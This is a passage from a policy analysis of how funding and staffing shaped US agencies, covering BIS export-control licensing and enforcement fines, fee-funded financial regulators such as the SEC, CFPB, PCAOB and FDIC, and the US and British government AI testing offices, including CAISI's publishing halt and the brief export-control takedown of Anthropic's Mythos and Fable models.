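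BIS cannot spend money on employees it has not yet hired. The 2027 request and Kessler's testimony imply that Congress funded about 629 posts for 2026. If the personnel office counts staff the same way, about a third of those posts were empty early in the year. BIS hoped to bring in 100 people by July. Even if it succeeded and nobody else left, it would have to hire more than 500 others to fill the 1,077 posts it wants for 2027. That is more people than it employed at the start of 2026.

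New recruits also cannot quickly replace those who left. Nine of the departing senior officials had worked at BIS for at least ten years, under presidents of both parties. A person familiar with the agency told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled employees who would not change how they worked. Even if that is true, BIS lost their knowledge of chips, buyers and evasion.

The workload grew at the same time. Export Administration also investigates whether imports threaten national security, and the president uses its findings to impose tariffs. Kessler told Congress that BIS had opened more than a dozen of these investigations. Some Export Administration staff therefore had to study imports of lumber and trucks while chip companies waited for export licenses.

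It is harder to say how much of the licensing delay came from the loss of staff. BIS processed about 174 applications per Export Administration post in 2023. If a fifth of those people had gone by 2025, the ratio that year was almost the same, so fewer staff could explain the whole fall in output. But people left gradually, and not everyone in the unit handles licenses. There are also at least three other explanations:

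- Applications fell by 15% between 2024 and 2025, according to the person familiar with BIS. Some of that drop may itself reflect the delays, if companies decided it was pointless to apply.
- BIS stopped processing new applications in February 2025 for a policy review, then lifted and restored the pause several times, as Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Agencies Still Issuing Subpoenas Despite Employee Departures, Lawyer Says* (2025) reported.
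- Several of Bloomberg's sources said that Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license. BIS handles more than a hundred a day, and his predecessors rarely got involved in individual cases.

The person familiar with BIS accepted that the administration had taken more control, but denied that this caused a backlog, and also blamed the 43-day government shutdown. The shutdown may have reduced the total for calendar year 2025, but it cannot explain the low figure in BIS's annual report, because it began just after fiscal year 2025 ended.

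Hiring more licensing officers would do little about delays caused by a pause or by one official's review, and it might lengthen the queue for that official's approval. Some delays may also reflect more careful review. White House spokesman Kush Desai said the administration had ended the "rubberstamping" of sensitive decisions. That is a weaker defense of delays to routine sales to allies. According to the chip industry's trade association, its members waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licenses to export chips to countries such as Canada, Japan and Britain.

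The slowdown in rulemaking looks even more political. In October 2025 Kessler promoted a rule that would have extended the Entity List's restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies. China responded by threatening American access to rare earth magnets, and the administration suspended the rule as part of a trade truce. Warren cited a Reuters report that the government had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks. More staff would not have changed either decision. Still, BIS has lost people who could draft replacement rules, and its office for working with allies on export controls had no staff, according to Bloomberg's sources.

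BIS has also been doing less to help companies follow the rules. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, reports that BIS is emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* adds that government training and outreach have slowed. A company that gets no advice is more likely to break a complicated rule by accident, which creates work for enforcement agents.

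### Would more agents pay for themselves?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House appropriators that new agents would pay for themselves. He said they stop illegal sales, fine the companies and "make way, way more revenue for the United States of America". Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* puts the cost of the 290 agents and 23 support specialists at nearly $152 million, or about $525,000 per agent. To cover that cost, each new agent would have to bring in at least $525,000 a year on average.

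Peters's testimony supplies the best evidence for the claim, and BIS's own 2026 request the best evidence against it.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $86 million | $87 million |
| Civil penalties and criminal fines | about $11.5 million | $192 million |
| Forfeitures | about $3 million | $81 million |
| Fines and forfeitures per dollar of budget | $0.17 | $3.14 |

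Fines alone came to about $1.3 million per agent in 2025, well above the cost of a new agent, but less than $80,000 per agent in 2024. The claim was therefore true in 2025 but badly wrong the year before. Fines rose nearly 17-fold on almost the same budget, so something other than the unit's size must explain most of the increase. It could have been a tougher policy on penalties, as Kessler suggests, or a few large investigations that happened to finish in 2025.

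A few large cases can account for most of the penalties BIS imposes. Its $95 million penalty against the software company Cadence Design Systems was larger than the enforcement unit's annual budget, and the Applied Materials settlement was nearly three times as large. BIS says its agents have generated an average of more than $3.3 million each in penalties per year since 2012, but that average includes $1.19 billion from the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE in 2018 and $300 million from the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023. At that rate, 150 agents would generate almost $500 million a year, but by Kessler's count, BIS imposed $324 million in 2025, its breakthrough year, and $16 million in 2024.

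The average is also a poor guide to how much an additional agent would bring in. Agents probably work on the biggest cases first, so another 290 might bring in less per person. But each agent already had about 19 leads waiting in addition to open cases, and some of those leads could be valuable. The Congressional Budget Office estimated how much revenue additional IRS enforcement spending would produce, whereas BIS has offered only its past totals.

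The law also limits the fines agents can collect. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters wants Congress to consider raising it, and noted that the limit for arms exports is about $1.2 million per violation. A higher limit could increase fines without any new agents, which would make it still harder to tell whether the agents had paid for themselves.

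Even if the claim is correct, the fines go to the Treasury, and BIS still needs an appropriation to hire anyone. The claim may persuade legislators to vote for the money, but it also gives them a reason to cut the budget when fines are low, as they were in 2024.

Revenue is a poor measure of whether export controls work. If companies obey the rules because they expect to be caught breaking them, fines should eventually fall, and a successful enforcement unit would look like a waste of money. The largest fines have come from established companies that can afford to pay. The chip smugglers Peters and Kessler described were facing criminal charges, and a small trading company set up to move servers to China may have little money to pay a fine. If BIS had to prove that fines cover the cost of its agents, the agents would have a reason to pursue large companies' licensing mistakes before smugglers.

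## Financial regulators paid for by fees

The main bank supervisors don't need Congress's permission to spend. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, charges those banks for its work. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, charges insurance premiums. The leaders of both agencies decide how much to spend. By contrast, BIS cannot spend the fines it collects, and the SEC cannot set its own budget even though its fees cover all its costs.

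Fees therefore fund both the SEC and the bank supervisors, but only the bank supervisors set their own budgets. Since 2025, some agencies that set their own budgets have lost at least as large a share of their staff as agencies that depend on Congress. If cuts after a failure depended on the annual vote in Congress, the agencies that set their own budgets should have escaped them.

### The case for letting the SEC set its own budget

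Joel Seligman, a law professor and historian of the SEC, argued in *Self-Funding for the Securities and Exchange Commission* (2004) that Congress should let the SEC pay its own costs and set its own budget, as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, does. His main concern was that legislators see little reason to pay for investor protection when share prices are rising and investors are making money. The SEC needs more staff at those times, because companies sell more securities and fraud spreads.

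Between 1993 and 2000, the value of securities that companies filed to sell rose from $868 billion to $2.3 trillion, while the SEC's staff grew by only 5%. The staff had shrunk in an earlier period, from 1,678 in 1941 to 667 in 1955. Seligman found that fraud increased seriously after both periods, and that large staff increases came only after the fraud.

The SEC collected about twice its budget in fees in 1993 and more than five times its budget in 2001. The surplus went to the Treasury.

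Under Seligman's plan, the SEC would set its fees to cover its costs and build up a reserve for years when fee income fell. It would send Congress an audited financial statement every year. Congress could still question the SEC's leaders and change the agency's powers by law.

Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993 to 2001, proposed self-funding in his first year. The House passed a version of it, but some senators objected and it failed. Levitt later called the attempt "naive", because "Congress was unwilling to give up the pursestrings".

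Congress had a reason to keep control of agency budgets. If an agency set its own budget, legislators would need a new law to impose a condition like the one the House tried to attach to the IRS's enforcement money in 2013. Seligman calls budgetary control a "crude technique", but accepts that accountability is the difficult question for self-funding. The plan would use audits and hearings to hold the agency accountable, but these work only if the agency cooperates.

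Self-budgeting would probably have spared the SEC the freeze of 2005 to 2007, but it would have done much less to help the agency catch Madoff. Seligman also credits self-funding for the Federal Reserve's professionalism, but the Fed, as a central bank, has prestige and legal protections that the SEC lacks, so comparing the two can't show how much self-funding matters.

Former SEC officials revived the idea during the 2011 budget fight. They argued in a letter that self-budgeting lets bank supervisors plan several years ahead and hire quickly in a crisis (Hamilton, 2011, *Former Senior SEC Officials Urge Congress to Adequately Fund the Commission*). They added that these supervisors use the power prudently because they know Congress can take it away.

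Congress had just done so. The Office of Thrift Supervision set its own budget and funded it with fees from the savings banks it supervised. One of them, Washington Mutual, paid more than a tenth of those fees before it collapsed in 2008. After the office's failure, the Dodd-Frank Act abolished it but preserved much of its capacity by moving its staff and duties to other bank supervisors.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

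Dodd-Frank also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees mortgages, credit cards and other loans. The bureau gets its funding from the Federal Reserve, not from fees on firms. Every quarter its director decides how much it reasonably needs, and the Fed must transfer that amount, up to a cap. The cap was originally 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted each year for labor costs. If the bureau needs more, it has to ask Congress.

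Lenders argued in court that this arrangement broke the constitutional rule that no money may leave the Treasury without an appropriation. An appeals court agreed in 2022, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2024 by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and the purposes for which an agency may use it. It does not have to be annual. Congress may therefore give a regulator permanent funding, but the ruling does not stop a later Congress from reducing it.

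Congress did so in July 2025, when it lowered the cap from 12% to 6.5%. The change would have reduced that year's maximum from about $823 million to $446 million. Republicans put it in a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. An earlier Senate draft would have set the cap at zero, but the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what such a bill may contain, ruled that out.

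The cut does not fit the loop, because it did not follow a failure to protect consumers. Republicans had tried to limit the bureau's funding for most of its existence, mainly because they thought it did too much. In November 2026, at the request of a Republican subcommittee chairman, an inspector general reported on the bureau's conduct under its previous director, Rohit Chopra. According to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Leads First Democratic Hearing Since November’s Landslide Victory* (2026), the inspector general found that Chopra had followed the proper procedures. The Democrats are a partisan source, and the report, which weakens the Republicans' case, came only after the cut had become law.

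Self-budgeting protected the bureau for about 14 years. Opponents had to pass a law to cut its funding, as with the IRS's multi-year money, and they failed even in 2017 and 2018, when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

### A director who refused the money

The greater danger came from inside the bureau. In February 2025 President Trump made Russell Vought, his budget director, acting head of the CFPB. The next day Vought requested no money from the Federal Reserve. He called the bureau's $711.6 million balance "excessive in the current fiscal environment" in a post on X, according to Banking Dive.

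That request did not threaten the bureau at first, because it could operate on its reserves. By November it had nearly used them up, and government lawyers expected it to run out of money in early 2026. Vought, who had said in an October interview that he was working to "close down the agency", still declined to ask for more.

Vought relied on a new memo from the Justice Department. By law, the bureau's money comes from the "combined earnings" of the Federal Reserve System, and the memo interpreted earnings as profits. The Fed had been losing money since September 2022, because raising interest rates to fight inflation also raised the interest it pays on the balances that banks keep with it. Suppose the Fed takes in $100 and pays out $110 in interest. It has $100 from which to pay the bureau if "earnings" means revenue, but nothing if it means profits.

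Some lawyers outside the government defended the memo. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) argued that letting the bureau draw money while the Fed runs losses creates a serious constitutional problem. But both the Fed and the CFPB had consistently interpreted earnings as revenue. The new interpretation would also make funding for consumer protection depend on interest rates, so raising rates to fight inflation could leave the bureau without money.

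Vought instead told Congress that the bureau needed an appropriation, and government lawyers admitted they did not know whether Congress would provide one. Relying on an appropriation would have made the CFPB the kind of agency that Dodd-Frank was designed to avoid.

Three federal judges rejected the theory. Amy Berman Jackson, in Washington, did so on December 30, 2025, in a case the bureau's union had brought to challenge the bureau's dismantling. Vought requested and received money ten days later. In March 2026, a California judge ruled against him in *Order Granting Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The government had argued that the dispute was over because the Fed was profitable again by the memo's definition; the Fed's accumulated losses had fallen from $243.8 billion to $243.7 billion.

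The broadest ruling came in Oregon on September 25, in a suit by 22 states and the District of Columbia. According to *State of New York v. Vought* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse), the court held that the Fed's earnings are everything it takes in before expenses, that the CFPB's director has a duty to request funds, and that the Fed must transfer what the director finds reasonably necessary. The order applies to Vought's successor as acting director, Mark Paoletta, according to *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The director still decides what is "reasonably necessary", so a hostile director could ask for very little.

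### Where the bureau stands in late 2026

The bureau has its funding, but its staff is much smaller. The figures below come from GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (December 2026) and the bureau's layoff plan. The staff totals are calculated from GAO's percentages.

| | Early 2025 | 2026 | Under the layoff plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | about 1,720 | about 1,040 (July) | about 570 |
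| Enforcement staff | 254 (authorized posts) | 137 | 50 |

The 679 people who left by July 2026 retired or resigned. GAO found that over the same period, the bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It started one new case under its new priorities, whereas in earlier years it had started between eight and 56. The bureau told GAO that it wanted to reduce the burden on firms and respect the limits of its authority. These choices about what to enforce would have reduced its output even with a full staff.

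In its plan, the CFPB describes further layoffs as essential for staying under the lower cap, but also as a reflection of the leadership's "discretionary priorities". Those priorities probably account for much of the plan, because the cap fell by 46%, while the plan would raise the staff loss from the almost 40% who had already gone to 67%. Fixed costs such as rent could explain part of the difference, but the bureau has also closed its regional offices and leased a smaller headquarters.

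The CFPB layoffs are on hold for now. The bureau and its union agreed to wait for a permanent director, and a judge turned the agreement into an order (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). Trump nominated Brian Johnson, a former deputy director, in June. A Senate committee sent the nomination to the full Senate in September on a party-line vote (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*). Confirmation would end the order's protection for many of the remaining staff, although the layoff plan also faces other litigation.

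The lower cap on the CFPB's funding will outlast any one director. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *GAO details CFPB reorganization, funding cuts and litigation* (2026) calls it a "durable constraint" because court victories over layoffs would not restore the money. In July, Vought asked the House to restrict the bureau's funding and authority further.

Staff losses have already caused the kind of trouble the loop would produce. In October a federal watchdog found that the bureau had not promptly fixed serious weaknesses in its computer security, and that departures had made it harder to protect its systems, according to Law360's *CFPB Audit Flags Cybersecurity Gaps Amid Staff Departures*. Unlike in the loop, however, an earlier failure had not caused the staff losses.

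The bureau's dealings with GAO also show a weakness in Seligman's plan for accountability. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), published in January, reported that the bureau declined to meet auditors and did not supply the information they requested. The bureau cited the lawsuits, but GAO did not accept them as a legal excuse. For the December report, the bureau provided documents and many written answers, but none about trends in its supervision. An agency that needs an appropriation can also ignore auditors, but a congressional committee can respond in its next budget bill.

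### The audit regulator created after Enron

Enron's auditors approved its false accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 therefore created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that inspects the firms that audit public companies. The SEC appoints the board's members.

The board funds itself with a levy, mostly on public companies, and larger companies pay more. It needs no appropriation, but the SEC must approve the budget it drafts each year. Enron's collapse thus led to a protected income for audit inspection, while the SEC's own budget rose after the scandal but was soon frozen.

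Congress also left the levy in place after prosecutors charged former PCAOB employees in 2018 with leaking the board's confidential inspection plans to KPMG. The accounting firm wanted to do better in its PCAOB inspections.

The serious threat came in 2025, without a comparable new scandal. In May the House passed a version of the bill that later lowered the CFPB's cap. The House version would have moved the PCAOB's duties to the SEC and ended the levy. Audit inspections would then have competed with the SEC's other work for money from its annual appropriation. Supporters of a merger argued that the two bodies duplicated each other's work and that one could do the job more cheaply. The provision was dropped after the Senate parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a reconciliation bill.

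The SEC could shrink the PCAOB without Congress. For 2026 it approved a budget of $362 million, about 9% less than the previous year's $400 million, and sharply reduced board members' pay. The cut saved money for the companies that pay the levy, not for taxpayers. The levy would have raised the larger sum just as easily, but the SEC would not approve it, so the board's protected income did not protect its budget.

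### What the reviews of Silicon Valley Bank blamed

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is a test case for letting regulators set their own budgets, because the bank's main federal supervisor, the Federal Reserve, does not depend on Congress for its budget and had no shortage of money. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

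In an April 2023 review of its own supervision, the Fed first blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers for failing to manage basic risks. It also found that its supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank had become as its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, and that when they did find problems, they did too little to make the bank fix them. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In a separate review that month, GAO also found that supervisors had been too slow to escalate their concerns.

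The Fed's review partly blamed policy. Congress had loosened the rules for banks of this size in 2018, the retreat that Coffee describes, and the Fed had loosened them further. The review also blamed a change in attitude among the Fed's leaders, which had made supervisors more hesitant. Michael Barr, the Fed official who led the review, already favored tighter rules, so these conclusions suited his agenda, but the evidence about the unresolved warnings does not depend on them.

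Staffing played a smaller part. Between 2016 and 2022, the Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. The Fed chose not to hire more supervisors, although it could have done so and Congress had not imposed the decline.

The FDIC had a different problem. It could pay for examiners but could not find or keep enough of them. It was the main federal supervisor of Signature Bank in New York, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. The FDIC's own review blamed poor management at the bank, but also admitted that a shortage of examiners had delayed the agency's work. Since 2020, about 40% of the posts on its team for large banks in New York had been vacant or filled by temporary staff.

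### Cuts that saved taxpayers nothing

If Congress had controlled these budgets every year, some legislators might have demanded cuts after the failures of 2023. The deep staff cuts came two years later, after a change of president. The Revolving Door Project's *Cutting Crooks Some Slack* (2025) reports that the FDIC had lost just under a fifth of its staff by December 2025 and that the OCC had also cut its supervision teams heavily. The group advocates against the administration and gives no number for the OCC, but its FDIC figure is close to the losses at agencies that depend on Congress for their budgets.

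| Agency | Who approves its yearly spending | Staff lost |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Congress | 18% in fiscal 2025 |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission | Congress | 15% by December 2025 |
| IRS | Congress, apart from its multi-year money | about 25% in the first half of 2025 |
| FDIC | its own board | just under 20% by December 2025 |
| CFPB | its director, up to a cap | almost 40% from January 2025 to July 2026 |

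The percentages cover different periods, so small gaps between them mean little. Still, agencies with their own money did not lose noticeably fewer people. The most likely reason is that, as with the IRS's multi-year money, the pressure came from the president, whose appointees run these agencies however they are funded.

Banks pay for the FDIC and the OCC, so saving public money cannot justify the cuts at either agency. Lowering banks' costs has some value, and an agency paid for by industry can also be overstaffed, but the FDIC's review had just described a shortage of examiners.

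The failure of Silicon Valley Bank is an even weaker justification for the cuts. Neither the OCC nor the FDIC was the bank's main supervisor, and the official reviews called for faster and more forceful supervision, not fewer supervisors. The government-wide staff reductions and the new appointees' wish for lighter regulation explain the cuts better than the failure, which happened two years earlier.

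The strongest argument for linking the failure to staffing concerns the Federal Reserve. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, who had succeeded Barr as its head of supervision, announced a plan to shrink the supervision division in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026. Bowman argues that examiners spend too much time on procedures and paperwork and too little on serious financial risks. The 31 open warnings give her argument some support, because one more warning is unlikely to have saved the bank. But the Fed can change what examiners look at without cutting their number, and it still needs staff to make banks act on the warnings they already have.

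## Government AI testing bodies in the United States and Britain

The United States has no AI regulator. The closest equivalent is a small office in the Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies submit their models voluntarily, and no law requires anyone to act on the results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work with several times the funding. During 2026 the American office lost two directors, and the Trump administration restricted what it could publish and then drew its staff closer to the White House. The office had not failed publicly before these changes.

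### Three names in three years

At President Biden's direction, the Commerce Department set up the office in November 2023 and called it the AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a century-old agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with it.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The office kept testing models, but with more emphasis on national security and foreign competitors.

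The office got its third name, CAISSI, after President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in an order of September 29, 2026, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office negotiates voluntary agreements with developers, runs unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and compares American models with foreign ones. The same few people who look for dangers in American companies' products must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

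Congress funds the Commerce Department's AI testing office but has never written its duties into law, so the department could rename and redirect it without a vote in Congress. The SEC, the IRS and the FAA can lose money or staff, but a president cannot change their basic mandates without Congress.

### What $10 million buys

Congress appropriated $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. With inflation at about 3% a year, that was a real cut of roughly 6% over a period when AI models became far more capable. The office also had a $10 million loan to spend over 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Counting half the loan, it had about $15 million for 2026.

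The loan period ended with fiscal year 2026 in September. The current stopgap law usually continues only last year's appropriation, so unless something has replaced the loan, the office has lost a third of its money without any legislator voting for a cut.

Congress rejected proposed cuts to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and raised its funding. NIST received $1.85 billion for 2026, according to a letter to House appropriators from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies. Only about half a percent of that went to CAISI. The letter's recipients included Hal Rogers, whose subcommittee also funds BIS, the export control agency. BIS's budget rose by $44 million that year, more than four times CAISI's entire appropriation.

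The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that signed the same letter, has estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all the tasks the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan gives it, or $26 million for a limited version. The tasks include developing tests, monitoring foreign AI and advising other agencies. IFP estimated how many people each task would take and assumed that an employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and support. It then added 10% for other overheads, and on top of that 10% for outside contracts and 8% for computing.

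On those assumptions, each employee costs about $454,000 in total. The table uses that figure to estimate how many people each of the main sums under discussion could support, not how many the office employs.

| Yearly sum | Where it comes from | Employees it could support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2026 appropriation | 22 |
| $15 million | 2026 appropriation plus half the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | House bill to put CAISI into law | 44 |
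| $26 million | IFP's limited version | 57 |
| $27 million | president's request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's full version | 185 |
| $100 million | withdrawn amendment to the House bill | 220 |

IFP's figure may be too high because it priced every task in a plan that recommends actions without legally requiring them. It could also be too low if testing newer models takes much more computing power. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the House bill, thinks the office will need closer to $100 million a year. But he withdrew his amendment for that sum, conceding that nobody could yet know the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize the money but not provide it.

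More money alone would not solve the hiring problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House science committee in July that the people who can test these models can easily earn more in industry. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 and says senior researchers would need more than the normal federal pay scale allows. The House bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the office can hire. After Enron, the SEC could not spend all of a budget increase that was far smaller in proportion than a jump from $15 million to $84 million.

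### Britain and the European Union

In July 2026, AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. The two ratios use different totals for CAISI, but both imply that AISI has $80 million to $90 million a year. AISI may therefore have nearly twice as much money per employee as CAISI, which could pay for more computing, outside research or higher salaries.

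That is close to IFP's estimate of what CAISI needs, but IFP used AISI's staffing as one of its benchmarks, so the match does not independently support the estimate. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of government spending that Britain devotes to AISI. This comparison overstates the gap, because testing a model costs about the same in either country, regardless of the size of the government.

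AISI's work is also more visible than CAISI's. Transformer points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found problems and reported them privately, but the companies evidently considered AISI's findings worth publishing.

Like CAISI, AISI cannot order a company to change or withdraw a model. Its influence comes partly from its staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to the work of regulators. A hostile government could remove these connections more easily than duties set by law, but so far governments have wanted AISI's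 advice.

The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. Since August 2, 2026, the office, which is part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. In 2025, the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff. These included lawyers, administrators and people who promote AI research and adoption, so far fewer could examine a frontier model in detail. If one of these models causes serious harm in Europe, the public will have a clearer reason to blame the AI Office than AISI or CAISI, because it had the power to intervene.

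### A director, a website and a publishing halt

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the American office. Burns was out after four days. The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. The administration had been fighting the company since February, when the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk" for refusing to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took the job.

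In May the Commerce Department removed a part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation.

The administration then gave important testing work to other bodies. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that lets companies give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order put three bodies in charge of setting up classified tests of the models' hacking abilities: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic spying and code-breaking, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, hospitals and other essential services. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, got only a consultative role.

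The NSA knows more about hacking than NIST does, and it can work with secret information. CISA is a stranger choice, since it had lost a third of its staff under Trump and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the administration. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation and reports that some officials thought the order assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

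A week after the order, the Journal reported that officials, including White House national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the administration carried out the order. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

There is a good reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a test network could help criminals do the same. But CAISI runs unclassified tests, and it could leave out dangerous details while still telling the public how risky a model is. Republican senator Ted Budd of North Carolina agreed that the NSA's skills were critical, but asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish where possible, because businesses and researchers use its findings (Budd, 2026). His example was CAISI's work on security flaws in models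 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The office still published some work during the halt. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model was probably the most capable model with publicly downloadable weights at the time of its release. The office has also continued to publish guidance on testing methods. But in August members of Congress began asking why the assessments had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still reported that the office had stopped publishing its research.

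A publishing halt could hurt CAISI's budget because the center has less to show legislators when it asks for money. It could also protect the budget, because outsiders have less chance of noticing poor work, which makes a cut after a publicized failure less likely.

### The decisions on Mythos and Fable

Three days after the Journal's report, the Commerce Department forced two of the world's most capable models offline, with little involvement from CAISI.

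Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding security flaws in software, which can help a bank or hospital repair its systems or help an attacker break into them. Anthropic therefore gave an early version to only about 40 organizations. In June it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, to the general public.

On June 12 BIS used its powers to control chip exports to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic took the models down but publicly objected to the order. According to Fortune (2026), the government was worried that users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that the warning came from Amazon, which had raised concerns about Anthropic's safety with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

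CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its technical abilities. Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the outcome. It cites Politico's list of the officials in the first discussions, which includes Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler and three White House aides, but not Fall. Fall did hold technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday.

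Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. In late June the department let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, eighteen days after the takedown, it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to steps to limit misuse of Fable 5's hacking abilities, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). CAISI's part was small but perhaps not negligible, since Fall's meetings may have helped shape those steps.

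A testing office need not make such decisions itself, because blocking a product used around the world does economic and diplomatic harm that elected leaders should weigh. But a warning from another company apparently influenced the decision more than the government's own tests did. The FAA had a similar weakness when its managers overruled their engineers, and more staff alone would not have fixed either problem.

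### Closer to the White House

Fall resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the office's acting head. The Commerce Department said it could name a permanent director within weeks, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, but the office still had none in November.

In October the administration planned to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the office. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the office's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

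Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the office's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Supporters think the change could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos episode lends the supporters some weight, since testers who worked for the White House might at least have been included in the discussions. But the move also gives more control to Cairncross, who had already helped to stop the office from publishing.

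### Weakened without a failure

These events do not fit the loop, because nobody in the administration said that CAISI had missed a danger or done poor work. The stated reasons were security, coordination and, for Burns, an unspecified change of direction. Burns was reportedly removed because of his connection to Anthropic.

Mythos arguably exposed a failure. IFP says the government was largely unprepared for the model's hacking abilities, even after more than a year of warnings, and that CISA still had no access to it weeks after its release. Officials who blamed CAISI for this might have wanted the NSA to take over. The complaint about coordination comes closest to blaming CAISI, but it concerned the Commerce Department as a whole, and the remedy was to bring the testers closer.

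The administration also seems unlikely to want to punish CAISI through its budget. The president's request for 2027 would nearly triple the office's appropriation to $27 million, including $16 million for faster testing and other new work. The administration prepared the request before Mythos appeared, but Kratsios repeated in July that the office "can certainly benefit from more resources".

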